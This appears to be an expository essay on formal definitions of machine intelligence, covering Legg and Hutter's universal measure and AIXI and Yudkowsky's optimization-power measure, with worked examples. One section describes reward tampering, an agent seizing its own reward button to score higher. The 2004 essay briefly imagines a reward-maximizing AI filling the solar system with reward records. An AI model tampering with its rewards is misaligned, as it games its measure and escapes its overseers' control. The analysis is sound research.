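There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter chose the simplicity prior because, after any amount of experience, many hypotheses still fit what an agent has seen, and an intelligent agent prefers the simplest. They reasoned that a test should reward agents, on average, for preferring the simplest hypothesis.

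Legg and Hutter add "on average" because intelligent choices sometimes turn out badly. In one of their examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who answers yes gets the note. After a dozen rounds any sensible player answers yes, but on the 13th round the questioner shoots a player who says yes. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. The measure gives the environment with the gun a lower weight than the one without it, for the same reason that it gave a lower weight to the office with an exception on 12 March.

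The weights depend on an environment's complexity, not its difficulty. A very complex environment might give the agent the full reward whatever it does. A program that rewards an agent for factoring larger and larger numbers is fairly short, but it defines an environment in which it is hard to do well.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes universal intelligence as expected performance weighted by likelihood, and treats simpler environments as more likely. This makes the weights a claim about what the world is like. Legg and Hutter's argument supports only building a test that rewards the use of Occam's razor, as IQ tests do. An agent that does well on such a test will do well in the actual world only if that world is also simple in the right way.

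### Two agents and two environments

Suppose only two environments exist, one with a complexity of 3 bits and one with a complexity of 5 bits. (Real environments would need much longer programs.) Agent A is very good in the simpler one and nearly useless in the other. Agent B is fair in the simpler one and very good in the other.

| Environment | Weight | A's expected reward | B's expected reward |
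|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 1/8 = 0.125 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 = 0.03125 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A scores 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.03125 × 0.1, or about 0.116. B scores 0.125 × 0.6 + 0.03125 × 0.9, or about 0.103. A is more intelligent by this measure, even though B earns 1.5 in total and A earns only 1.0. The second environment is two bits more complex than the first, so rewards there count a quarter as much. B's lead of 0.8 in the second environment therefore counts as much as a lead of 0.2 in the first, where A leads by 0.3.

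If the second environment had a complexity of 4 bits rather than 5, B would win instead, by about 0.131 to 0.119. Changing the reference machine could easily change the complexity by one bit.

The effect becomes extreme with larger gaps. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, while an agent's score depends almost completely on those at or below 100. This objection is serious if one cares about skill in particular environments. The details that distinguish one office, language or legal system from another take bits to describe, so being good at any one of them adds almost nothing to the score. Legg and Hutter would reply that they intended this, because they wanted to measure general ability.

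### From the random agent to AIXI

Legg and Hutter check the formula against a series of agents whose ranking by intelligence seems obvious. The lowest-ranked agent acts at random. It still gets some reward, because some environments give reward whatever the agent does, but it can't exploit even the simplest pattern.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, also scores very low. It would earn nearly the full reward in the chess environment, but that environment has a small weight, and Deep Blue does nothing useful anywhere else. *Measuring the intelligence of a machine* (Fievet, 2005), a French magazine article about the measure, highlighted this result. "We are not trying to define intelligence in the human sense," Legg told Fievet, describing human intelligence as a special case of something more general.

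A very basic learner ranks above Deep Blue. It keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. It can't play chess competently, but it finds simple regularities in almost every environment.

Legg and Hutter then improve this learner in two steps. In one environment the agent earns reward only when its action differs from its previous one, so the best policy is to alternate between "up" and "down". The basic learner can't learn this policy because its table has no column for its own last action, but a second learner with a longer memory can.

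Both learners fail at a game with a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward immediately, while climbing earns nothing until the slide down, which earns much more. Over the first two cycles, resting earns 1/32 + 1/64, or about 0.05, while climbing and sliding earns 0.25. A learner that looks only at the next reward will nearly always rest. A third learner climbs because it adds up its estimates for the next two rewards.

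These comparisons are persuasive as illustrations, but Legg and Hutter argue for them informally. They say each learner generalizes the one before it and can adapt to anything the earlier one could. It may adapt more slowly, though, because a longer memory means a much bigger table to fill. Total reward is limited, so an environment may have given out most of it before the table is full. They acknowledge that it is usually hard to prove which of two more complex agents has the higher score.

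Legg and Hutter don't place human beings on the scale. People would do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the brain is specialized for processing input from the eyes and ears, while the environments in *E* send arbitrary symbols. Legg and Hutter even wonder whether people would score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms. Readers could take this as a surprising fact about people or as a reason to doubt the measure, and it is hard to say which without experiments.

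AIXI has the highest possible score. According to an identity in the 2006 report, an agent's score equals its expected reward in an unknown environment drawn at random according to the simplicity weights. (If the weights add up to less than 1, the remaining probability carries no reward.) AIXI is defined as the agent that maximizes this expected reward, so it ranks first for the same reason as in Hutter's order relation. Better support for its ranking comes from a theorem that Legg and Hutter cite, according to which AIXI's performance approaches the optimum in every environment where a general agent's can. Researchers still use the top of the scale as a reference point. *From AGI to ASI* treats intelligence as a continuum with AIXI at the upper end and places artificial superintelligence below it.

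### Incomputability and unlimited computing power

By 2007 Legg and Hutter had presented the measure at several conferences. The most common reaction was that an equation obviously can't define intelligence. One of the two researchers chased a man who held this view out of the conference centre and down the street, begging him to explain it. The second most common reaction was that the definition is obviously right and everybody already knew it. Other critics raised more substantive objections.

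Because *K* is incomputable, nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition needn't also serve as a test, and they compare intelligence with randomness. Under Per Martin-Löf's standard definition, an infinite sequence is random if it has no significant regularity. Nobody can check a sequence for every regularity, but if mathematicians had defined randomness as passing a fixed list of tests, someone could build a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all.

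This answer is good but incomplete, because the comparison slightly understates how much their measure depends on the reference machine. Changing the machine can change the order of agents, whereas it leaves the set of random sequences unchanged. For practical use, Legg and Hutter suggest replacing *K* with a quantity that also counts running time, such as Leonid Levin's Kt complexity. A very short program that runs for a billion years would then no longer count as simple. This may be an improvement, but it changes what the measure ranks highly, so a test built on it would estimate intelligence under a different definition.

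The other complaint about computing is that the formula ignores how much computing power an agent uses. Several definitions in Legg and Hutter's collection do consider limited resources, such as Ray Kurzweil's, which defines intelligence as the ability to make optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. Legg and Hutter call such additions either superfluous or wrong. If physics limits everybody's computing power, the limit applies whether or not a definition mentions it. If physics sets no such limit, it would be odd to call an extremely powerful machine unintelligent just because it used a lot of computing power. They add that a rat with human abilities wouldn't count as more intelligent than a human merely because its brain was smaller.

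Legg and Hutter take the same position on the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine, which holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table. Its inner workings seem stupid, but if a table like that could succeed across a huge range of environments, they wouldn't care how it did so.

The rat example is a fair point about brain size, but the argument works less well for time, because the environment in Legg and Hutter's framework waits for the agent to act. A program that takes a century over each action scores the same as one that makes the same choices in a second. Physical limits on computing don't fix this, since a slow program can obey them all and still be useless to anyone who needs an answer soon. So mentioning time isn't superfluous, and it doesn't seem wrong either, because a person who solves a puzzle in a minute usually seems cleverer than one who needs a week.

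Under Legg and Hutter's measure, an agent that learns from fewer observations scores higher because it collects more reward. They call computational efficiency a key goal of AI research but leave it out of the definition. Russell and Subramanian had built limited resources into their standard in 1995, and whether a definition of intelligence should include them is still an open question. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) observes that AIXI's ideal policy maximizes expected reward without counting the agent's own computation. It proposes counting everything from reading observations to updating beliefs as work.

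### No free lunch

Some critics thought that David Wolpert and William Macready's No Free Lunch theorem ruled out universal intelligence. The theorem implies that all search methods do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally. For example, half of all the ways to continue the sequence 0, 0, 0 begin with 0 and half begin with 1. If all of them count equally, predicting either digit will be right half the time. The computer scientist Bruce Edmonds concluded in 2006 that no agent could be intelligent in general.

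Legg and Hutter answer in one sentence that they don't count all environments equally. This is correct, and it is enough to answer the objection from the theorem. In *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009), Hutter returned to the subject and called the supposed obstacle a myth. He points out that even if all programs are treated as equally likely, the resulting distribution over universes can still be very uneven. A computer that runs random programs produces patterned output far more often than tossing a coin for each symbol would.

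But the answer depends heavily on the weights. An agent can be generally intelligent in this sense because the definition gives more weight to environments with patterns that short programs can describe, and anyone who rejects the weights has no reason to accept the ranking. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved a No Free Lunch result for a finite version of the measure and argued that the original needs a further constraint on the reference machine to be unbiased.

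Legg and Hutter allow that a more general theorem might one day establish a limit on the scores of computable agents. They say that if people scored above that limit, it would prove that something in human beings is incomputable.

### Whether reward can stand for every goal

Legg and Hutter thought that, with a little imagination, seemingly any game, problem or test could be expressed in terms of actions, observations and rewards. They answered a narrower objection, that a game can easily have a limit on its total reward but there is no clear reason the universe should. They replied that the universe has no rewards, because a reward is somebody's interpretation of the state of the world, as pain is the body's interpretation of touching something hot. A more accurate model would consist of an agent, an environment and a separate goal system that observes the environment and rewards the agent.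 They folded the goal system into the environment to keep the mathematics simple.

This deals with the limit but leaves open the broader question, which researchers have since made more precise. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) gives the complete conditions under which maximizing a sum of rewards can represent a goal, instead of declaring Sutton's hypothesis true or false. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes what these conditions exclude. Someone may be unable to compare two outcomes, or may value two things that can't be measured on a common scale. A reward function can't represent either case, because it assigns a number to each option and any two numbers can be compared.

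*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) adds an example from biology. An animal's temperature and blood sugar have lethal limits, so its drives work as minimum standards, and the paper argues that maximizing the average of a single reward can't represent them. Even if an environment rewarded an agent for staying within the limits, a reward maximizer would keep reducing a risk that was already tiny, whereas an animal that is warm and fed can stop.

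Some later results don't apply to Legg and Hutter's measure. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) discusses a proof that some preferences can't be represented by a Markov reward, which depends only on the present state and action. Legg and Hutter's rewards can depend on everything that has happened, so they can represent many more goals. For example, an environment could reward the robot for a second cup on the condition that it watered the plants the week before. But an environment can't reward an agent for something that happens after the agent stops receiving signals, and Dai pointed out in 2002 that people care about such things.

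These exceptions matter little for testing ability, because rewards can clearly define many varied tasks, and a test doesn't have to capture everything the agent cares about. They would matter much more to someone who wanted to describe a particular mind's goals as a reward function.

### Performance and motive

The formula represents an agent only as *π*, a rule that gives probabilities for actions, so a coin-tosser and a look-up table both have scores. *A Formal Definition of Intelligence for Artificial Systems*, Legg and Hutter's 2006 poster abstract, says that the agent need only produce output and receive input that includes a reward signal. The agent doesn't have to want the reward, or even distinguish it from the rest of its input.

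Legg and Hutter are less careful about this in their prose. They repeatedly describe the agent as trying to maximize its reward, and Fievet repeated that description for a general readership in 2005. It is a convenient way to explain the formula, but readers could easily conclude that being intelligent means wanting reward.

A low score can mean either that an agent is incapable or that it has a different goal. In an environment that rewards watering plants, the coffee robot that counts cups and ignores the button will keep making coffee and get no reward, however well it understands what the button is for. The most extreme case is an agent that tries to get as little reward as possible. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) points out that a very low score is just as hard to achieve as a very high one, because swapping each reward *r* for 1 − *r* turns the worst agent into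 the best. Legg and Hutter had noticed this exception. They call the random agent the least intelligent only among agents "not actively trying to perform badly", but their formula doesn't include an agent's motives.

To score near the maximum, an agent has to collect reward in almost all the simple environments, whatever earns it there, so it is reasonable to say that the agent behaves like a reward maximizer. It could behave this way because it calculates expected reward as AIXI does, because it looks up its actions in a table, or because it wants something else and expects that collecting reward will help it get that.

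Legg and Hutter's measure scores agents by the reward they earn, so the highest-scoring agent is a reward maximizer. If the measure had counted cups of coffee instead, that agent would have been a coffee maximizer. Their work therefore gave the universal-AI school a precise description of a perfectly intelligent reward maximizer, but no argument that intelligent machines in general will seek reward.

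The measure also did not penalize reward tampering. Some of the environments in *E* are like the office with the book and the button, where one action holds the button down. An agent that takes this action collects more reward and so scores higher. Legg and Hutter saw a related problem as early as April 2006. They wrote that the framework would become "meaningless" if the agent had complete control over its rewards, because a perfect agent could give itself the maximum for ever. Like Dai in 2002, they compared this to people taking drugs, but they took it as a reason to keep the reward outside the agent.

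## 2004–2008: Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence as optimization power

In May 2004, Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that a Friendly AI should work out what people would agree on if they knew more and had thought for longer, and then act on that. Yudkowsky (2004) kept using the term "artificial intelligence" but warned that it was misleading and that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. By October 2008 he had based a definition of intelligence on the idea of an optimization process and was measuring optimization in bits.

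### Why "optimization process"

Yudkowsky describes how he came to the idea in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a post from September 2008. In 2002 he had been writing about how natural selection produced human intelligence, and he thought of them as opposites because natural selection was blind and intelligence could look ahead. Then he tried to write a science-fiction story about a physical effect that forced a certain outcome to happen, along with any earlier events it required. The effect neither thought nor evolved anything. With this third case to compare, he saw that human intelligence, natural selection and the imaginary effect all restrict the future to a small part of what is possible. He called anything that does this an optimization process.

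Yudkowsky says he isn't sure what year he had the idea. It came after his 2002 writing, and the term appears in the May 2004 essay, so the idea came before Legg and Hutter published their first sketch in 2005, but after Hutter's 2000 paper. Yudkowsky may have had the idea before or after he argued about AIXI in early 2003.

Yudkowsky's main complaint about the usual vocabulary was that it makes people imagine a person. Someone who hears that an AI has goals may expect it to notice that those goals are foolish or that its programmers meant something else, though nobody would expect this of the device in the story. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, the chapter that Hibbard criticized, Yudkowsky (2006) warned against asking what AIs in general will want, because possible minds vary far more than human minds do. He described the practical task as choosing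 a particular powerful optimization process that we have good reason to expect will be beneficial.

The term "optimization process" also avoids the dispute over whether a machine can "really" be intelligent. As Yudkowsky pointed out in September 2008, if an AI wipes out humanity, everyone is dead whether or not the AI is called merely mechanical. He preferred "process" to "optimizer" because often no single agent does all the optimizing. A nuclear power station, for example, takes several crews of people, an economy and a history of science.

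An optimization process doesn't have to be a utility maximizer. On the SL4 mailing list in June 2004, Yudkowsky called the planned Friendly AI an optimization process and, in the same message, denied that human beings run on expected utility. In *Optimization and the Singularity* (23 June 2008), he conceded that neither humans nor evolution has a consistent utility function, so describing them as optimization processes is only an approximation.

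Yudkowsky gave a more specific picture of an AI in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, where it has a model that connects possible actions with their outcomes and a utility function that scores the outcomes. A designer could make the AI steer the future anywhere by changing the function. This is the utility maximizer of AI textbooks, which takes in sensory information but no reward. His 2004 essay does mention a reward button, as an example of a design that could go wrong. An AI with the button as its fixed goal might fill the solar system with ever-larger records of its total reward.

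### Counting the bits

Yudkowsky's example in the September post is a Toyota Corolla. Of all the ways to arrange its roughly 10²⁹ atoms, very few would make any kind of vehicle, and fewer still would make one that a driver liked as much. He proposed to measure how rare such results are, in four steps:

1. Rank all the possible outcomes by the preference ordering of the optimization process.
2. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that happened, including that one. If the outcomes have different weights, add up the weights instead.
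3. Divide by the total number, or total weight, of outcomes.
4. Turn the fraction upside down and take the base-2 logarithm.

For equally weighted outcomes, the optimization power behind an outcome *x* is therefore

$$OP(x)=\log_2\frac{|\Omega|}{|\{y\in\Omega : y\succeq x\}|}$$

where *Ω* is the set of possible outcomes and *y ⪰ x* means that *y* ranks at least as high as *x*.

Suppose the coffee robot's office can end the day in 1,024 equally weighted states, and the robot achieves the fourth-best. Four states, including that one, are at least as good, and 4/1,024 is 1/256. Since 256 is 2⁸, the robot has exerted 8 bits of optimization power. The best state would give it 10 bits and the worst would give it 0. Each additional bit halves the fraction of states that are at least as good as the one achieved, so at 20 bits that fraction is about one in a million.

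One good result may still be luck. A state picked at random from the 1,024 scores about 1.4 bits on average and has a 1 in 256 chance of scoring 8 or more.

The measure ignores how much better one outcome is than another. The robot scores 8 bits whether the fourth-best state is almost as good as the best or far worse. The measure also ignores differences that don't affect the preference ordering, and in *Measuring Optimization Power* Yudkowsky relates this to thermodynamics. In his example, a single switch determines whether the world survives, and nobody knows which way it is set. Forcing it to the safe setting removes one bit of disorder, which by the second law must go elsewhere, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. The photon's state doesn't affect the preference ordering. However many states the photon can be in, the switch is at the safe setting in half of the combined states of switch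 and photon, so the measure still gives 1 bit.

The weights matter much more. If the office usually ends up in one of the robot's four favourite states anyway, and those four have half the total weight, the fourth-best state is worth only 1 bit. Yudkowsky wanted the weights to describe what would happen without any optimization. That is easy to work out for a shuffled pack of cards but hard for an office, where the coffee machine and the people are themselves products of optimization, by human designers and by natural selection. One reader asked him how to choose the weights, and the choice can affect his measure as much as the reference machine affects Legg and Hutter's. Legg objected that a tiny target can be easy to hit. Later attempts to formalize or replace the measure include *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012) and *The ground of optimization* (2020).

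### Inferring what a process prefers

The calculation needs a preference ordering, which an observer often doesn't have. In the first comment under the September post, the economist Robin Hanson, who also wrote for Overcoming Bias, noted that without some restriction on the possible preferences, one could explain any behaviour as the optimization of something. For example, one could say that a stone rolling downhill prefers to be at the bottom.

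Yudkowsky's answer uses Minimum Message Length. Suppose someone has to send a record of the state of the office at the end of each of 30 days. Naming one state out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, so the record takes 300 bits. But if the robot always reaches one of its four favourite states, the sender can first describe the robot's preferences and power, then use only 2 bits a day to name the state it reached. If the description takes 100 bits, the whole message takes 160. The sender saves 8 bits a day, the same number as in the formula, so including the description makes the message shorter once the record covers at least 13 days. For a single day, it would make the message much longer.

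This test rules out spurious preferences. If 30 coin tosses give a random-looking string, claiming that a mind wanted exactly that string doesn't shorten the message, because describing the desire takes as many bits as listing the tosses. If a coin always lands heads, the short message "it always lands heads" is enough, and adding that the coin wants to land heads only makes it longer. Likewise, gravity is enough to describe the stone's motion, and adding a desire would only lengthen the description.

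Attributing preferences is most useful when an observer can predict where something will end up but not how it will get there. In *Belief in Intelligence* (October 2008), Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can predict that they will reach the airport, but not which turns his friend will take. Similarly, someone playing Deep Blue can be fairly sure of losing without foreseeing its moves. Yudkowsky adds that the usefulness of attributing preferences depends on the observer, because a mind powerful enough to predict our brains as we predict machinery would not need to describe us as wanting anything.

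Natural selection passes the test although it has no mind. A biologist who assumes that an animal's traits tend to help its genes spread can predict much about its eyes and teeth without knowing which mutations produced them. The measure requires only an ordering of outcomes, which the spread of genes supplies. Universal intelligence doesn't obviously apply to natural selection, which isn't an agent that receives observations and rewards.

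The ordering can break down, as when one version of a gene displaces a second, which displaces a third, which displaces the first. Yudkowsky doesn't count this cycle as optimization, because nothing is improving by any consistent standard. An observer can sometimes recognize optimization without knowing what it is for. Yudkowsky's example is a piece of alien machinery with flexible superconducting cables, which carry electricity so well that somebody must have designed them, whatever the aliens use the electricity for.

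Yudkowsky also treated the bits as direct evidence, writing that highly optimized events strongly suggest an optimization process. A commenter objected that this resembles a common misuse of p-values. If any optimizer present would have achieved at least 100 bits, then a result of only 10 bits is evidence that there was no optimizer, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 times. The commenter was right that a surprising result isn't enough, and that one has to compare how well each hypothesis predicts it. Minimum Message Length makes this comparison, because a sender who has announced an optimizer of at least 100 bits would need a long message to report a 10-bit result.

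### From power to intelligence

One reader of the September post objected that, by this standard, amputating a man's limbs would make him less intelligent. Yudkowsky replied that it would make him less powerful. In his view, intelligence is how efficiently someone uses time, computing power, senses and limbs to get results, so a man who could still get what he wanted without limbs would have to be very intelligent. In October Hanson asked a similar question about wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely things.

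Yudkowsky had once heard a senior AI researcher suggest measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. He thought using more of these resources should lower a system's score, so he proposed dividing its optimization power by the resources it used.

The other condition is that the optimization works across domains. Deep Blue could do nothing away from the chessboard. If the rules had allowed it, Garry Kasparov, the champion it beat, could have won by kicking the computer off the table. Deep Blue couldn't have prevented this, because its model of the game didn't include tables. Beavers build dams and bees build hives, but neither can do the other's work, while a person who has watched both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure.

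Evolution built the beaver and the bee, and it is broad because it can work through any chain of causes that affects reproduction. But it is extremely wasteful, because it has to test everything in real organisms. Yudkowsky expected that human engineers with 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would produce far better designs than biology has. By his definition, Deep Blue and the beaver fall short because they are narrow, and evolution falls short because it is inefficient.

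Like Legg and Hutter, Yudkowsky accepted that No Free Lunch theorems rule out a mind that succeeds in every possible universe, if all universes count equally. He described the human domain as roughly the not-too-complicated processes of an orderly universe. Legg and Hutter's formula weights every environment and adds up the results, but Yudkowsky offered no such rule. His bits measure one achievement in one space of outcomes, and "cross-domain" gives only rough guidance for comparing a mind that is excellent at two things with one that is fair at twenty.

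### What a definition has to do

On 29 October, two days after announcing his definition, Yudkowsky explained in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* what he had wanted from it. He started from Legg's collection of definitions, which he had mentioned in September, and dismissed those from dictionaries and psychologists as "black boxes containing human parts". He picked out three by AI researchers. Legg and Hutter's is about achieving goals in a wide range of environments, and Kurzweil's is about making the best use of limited resources. Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum define intelligence as the power to quickly find an adequate solution in what looks like an immense search space. Yudkowsky thought this was about as close to his own notion as anyone could come without measuring optimization in bits. Like his definition, it is about hitting a small target in a large space.

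The post proves that he knew Legg and Hutter's informal definition by then, but he doesn't discuss their formula in it.

Yudkowsky draws several of his criteria for a definition of intelligence from a comparison with flight. A definition should separate what a thing does from how it is built. The Turing test, which asks whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation, is like the rule that anything indistinguishable from a bird can fly, which is true but doesn't help anyone design an aeroplane. Designers also need a quantity such as lift to tell how close they are to getting off the ground. That quantity shouldn't be specific to one species. An IQ test for machines would be like a "Fly-Q" test that scored the Wright brothers' aeroplane against the average pigeon.

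The definition should also count creative shortcuts as intelligent. Removing the opponent's queen by hand is cheating in chess, but a similar move outside a game may be clever. The definition should give a very high score to anything that could build its own nanotechnology and surround a star with solar collectors, and a low score to anything that couldn't build a wooden wagon even if it had hands and wanted to.

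Yudkowsky had two further reasons for measuring rarity instead of utility. He wanted to compare minds that have different utility functions, and to recognize intelligence by observation, without assuming that something has a utility function at all. A mind's average utility allows neither. The zero point and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, so an average of 27 for one mind can't be meaningfully compared with an average of 2 for another. Rescaling the utilities doesn't change the ranking of outcomes, so the number of bits stays the same. Legg and Hutter avoid the problem differently, by giving every agent the same rewards and limiting the total to 1.

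Yudkowsky would also have liked a practical test, but he gave up on having one. Nobody can calculate exact optimization power for a real-world problem, so he offered his measure as an ideal that practical methods can only approximate. Legg and Hutter had defended their incomputable measure in much the same way.

### Hanson's production function

Hanson argued that even if one measures output in Yudkowsky's bits, "dividing by the resources used" makes little sense. Economists describe a producer with a production function, which gives the output on a task for every combination of inputs and features. The function shows how much output rises when a particular input increases.

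Yudkowsky replied that such a rate also divides output by resources, only in smaller amounts. This is a weak answer, because a production function allows the rate to change as the inputs grow, while a single ratio doesn't show the change. His own example supports Hanson. One mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion, so both score 40 bits per trillion operations. Yet Yudkowsky thought the second mind was probably much better designed. A comparison with blind search supports his judgment. Random guessing takes about 2⁴⁰ tries, or 1.1 trillion, to hit a 40-bit target, so if each guess took one operation, the first mind would be doing no better than chance. The second mind hits an 80-bit target with two trillion operations, while random guessing would take about 10²⁴ tries.

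He had better arguments against simply borrowing the economists' tools. Division requires interchangeable units, which information seldom has. For example, two copies of a file are worth about as much as one. Market prices can put different resources on a common scale, but the society has to set those prices, and it will set them badly if its hedge funds are stupid. An outsider also cannot use market prices to measure how intelligent the whole economy is.

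A mind's own choices also don't show how valuable each resource is. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that an ideal AI would balance its resources until it could gain nothing by moving a little computing power from one task to another. But if a mind gives up one unit of memory for two units of processing, an observer can't tell whether memory is really twice as valuable to it or the mind is twice as bad at using processors.

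Yudkowsky admitted that dividing by total resources "is handwaving", meant as a reminder to pay attention to the resources a mind uses. He could defend the claim that, between minds with the same resources, the one that achieves more is more intelligent. He accepted that this might give only a partial ordering, like Hutter's of 2000.

Hanson's objection applies to the word "efficient", and so to the step from optimization power to intelligence. It doesn't apply to the bits themselves, since a production function could use them as its output. Yudkowsky ended the post by asking economists for something better. That autumn he and Hanson debated how quickly a self-improving AI would gain power, which depends partly on how much extra optimization a mind gets from extra resources. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) still listed the returns on such investment as an open question.

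## Autumn 2008: Legg's objection, and the two measures on the same problems

When Yudkowsky introduced his measure in bits on 13 September 2008, Legg objected in the comments that the size of a target relative to the whole space isn't enough to characterize an optimizer's power. A tiny target in a gigantic space is trivial to find if the space is smooth and slopes towards the best point, but a bigger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the space has little structure, or if its structure leads the searcher the wrong way.

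A reader suggested converting hard spaces into easy ones before comparing the targets. Legg agreed that this is always possible, for example by listing the points from most to least desirable and picking the first. But whoever makes that list has already solved the problem, which leaves nothing to test the optimizer on.

Yudkowsky answered that a search space is easy only for a particular searcher. Someone who has lost his keys looks first in the most likely places, which is like giving those places more weight in the space of outcomes. With those weights, finding the keys in a coat pocket is unsurprising and counts as only a few bits of optimization. But the weights come from the searcher's intelligence, and Yudkowsky wanted to compare results with blind chance.

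Yudkowsky also thought that people confuse the work a program does with the work of writing it. A far better programmer than any human might find Deep Blue as easy to write as a program for the Fibonacci sequence, but Deep Blue would play just as well. Its programmers worked once and could then win any number of games by pressing a button, while Kasparov had to exert himself in every game. So Yudkowsky would compare Kasparov with Deep Blue, not with its programmers. Similarly, people make no effort to keep their hearts beating, but the brainstem and many networks of genes work at it continuously.

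Legg replied that he knew all this from his own work on defining machine intelligence, and that it hardly affected his objection. As far as he could see, only a strong believer in the No Free Lunch theorem could deny the objection. The theorem assumes that every possible problem counts equally. Under that assumption, any method needs about half a trillion tries on average to find a single target among a trillion points, so the size of the target does measure how hard it is to hit. Neither man thought the assumption held in the actual world. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, later used the mathematics of short programs to argue for a universal bias that lets one algorithm succeed in all interesting domains.

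In his last reply to Legg, Yudkowsky separated three quantities. The difficulty of a problem is how much mental effort it seems to take, the optimization power is how far the result beats chance, and the intelligence is what the optimizer used to reach that result. He added that he wouldn't call something an optimization process unless it reached the same goal on several occasions and from different starting points.

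Phil Goetz, another commenter, then gave the example of finding the point closest to the centre of a space. Adding dimensions can make the space as large as one likes without making the task harder. Legg pointed out that Yudkowsky had offered his bits as a way "to quantify the power of a mind". On problems like Goetz's, a very simple algorithm on modest hardware would get a massive score, and it clearly isn't a powerful mind. Yudkowsky didn't answer this in the thread.

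Legg was right about the September wording, but Yudkowsky already had a condition that would exclude Goetz's algorithm. Before Legg first commented in the thread, Yudkowsky had told another reader there that working across domains is part of what separates human intelligence and natural selection from the narrow AI programs of the time. The term "cross-domain" in his October definition was therefore not a concession to Legg.

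### A lamp and a password

Suppose a lamp has 40 switches, which gives 2⁴⁰ settings, or about 1.1 trillion. Each switch has one correct position that makes the lamp a little brighter, so only one setting makes it fully bright. A hill-climbing program flips one switch, flips it back if the lamp gets dimmer, and goes on to the next. It needs at most 80 flips. Since it reaches the best of 2⁴⁰ settings, it scores 40 bits of optimization power.

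Now suppose a lock has one correct password among 2²⁰ (1,048,576) and shows only whether a guess is right. Opening it scores 20 bits. Each wrong guess rules out only that password, so finding the correct one takes about 524,000 guesses on average. The lamp is much easier, even though its target is a million times rarer, because each flip halves the number of settings that could still be correct.

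Dividing by the resources used makes the mismatch worse. The hill-climber gains at least half a bit per flip, while the guesser needs about 26,000 guesses per bit. *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* summarizes Yudkowsky's definition with a different divisor, the amount of optimization that went into building the system. That doesn't help either, because a hill-climber is a very short program that took hardly any optimization to build, so its ratio is high.

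By Yudkowsky's full definition, the hill-climber is a powerful optimizer of lamps but has almost no intelligence, because it does badly on other problems. On the lock, every wrong guess looks the same, so the hill-climber can't tell whether it is getting closer.

The password isn't a good test of intelligence either. If the owner chose it at random, even the most intelligent person needs as many guesses on average as a program that tries every password in order. (A person might instead find a note with the password on it, and Yudkowsky wanted a definition to give credit for such shortcuts.) A commenter in *How to measure optimisation power*, a later LessWrong discussion, gave a better example. In one task, an AI has to find the number that, added to *x*, gives *z*. In the other, it has to find true-or-false values for the variables in a logical formula that give the whole formula a specified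 result. The tasks can be set up so that a random guess is equally likely to succeed at either, and both then earn the same number of bits. Finding the number takes one subtraction, but nobody knows a fast method that works for every formula. An AI that had such a method would be far more capable than one that could only subtract.

The lamp problem becomes deceptive if the lamp gets brighter with each switch moved to the wrong position, but the fully correct setting is still the brightest of all. The hill-climber then ends up with every switch wrong. Only one state is better, so it still scores 39 bits.

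To score the original lamp and the lock by universal intelligence, we have to turn them into environments that give rewards. Suppose each environment has a complexity of 30 bits, picks the correct setting or password at random, and gives a reward of 1 if the agent finds it within 100 cycles. The hill-climber always solves the lamp in time, so the lamp adds the full 2⁻³⁰ to its score. No agent has more than 100 chances in 1,048,576 of opening the lock, so the lock adds at most about a ten-thousandth as much to any agent's score. If the deadline were 1,048,576 cycles, an agent that tried every password in turn would be sure to get the full reward from the lock too.

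Giving each environment a fixed password instead makes little difference. Writing a typical password into the program adds about 20 bits, which divides the environment's weight by about a million, but there are about a million such environments.

The size of the space hardly matters in this calculation. If we doubled the number of switches and the deadline, solving the lamp problem would count as 80 bits of optimization power, but the hill-climber's expected reward would still be 1. The weight would barely change, because a program containing the number 80 needn't be much longer than one containing 40. Universal intelligence therefore avoids Legg's objection. The hill-climber gets credit for one simple environment, and adding switches to the lamp doesn't make up for its failures in other environments.

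### Ten million bits

In late October a commenter using the name Toby asked Yudkowsky for a precise example, and repeated the request under *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*. He imagined asking a program to output ten million bits that are either all the same as their neighbours or a nice-sounding song when played as an MP3 file. Only all zeros and all ones complete the first task, so success scores 9,999,999 bits of optimization power. Many more outputs are nice songs, so a song scores lower. Yet a few lines of code can print zeros, and composing seems to take much more intelligence.

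Yudkowsky replied that Toby found the zeros easy because he could see a short program for them, which his mind had invented with no apparent effort. A mind that couldn't see the pattern might struggle with the zeros and find songs easy. If someone could only guess at random and be told whether each guess was acceptable, the zeros would be harder to find. Another commenter objected that this changes the problem. If the tester graded each attempt from bad to good, a program that learned from the grades would find the zeros much more easily than a song.

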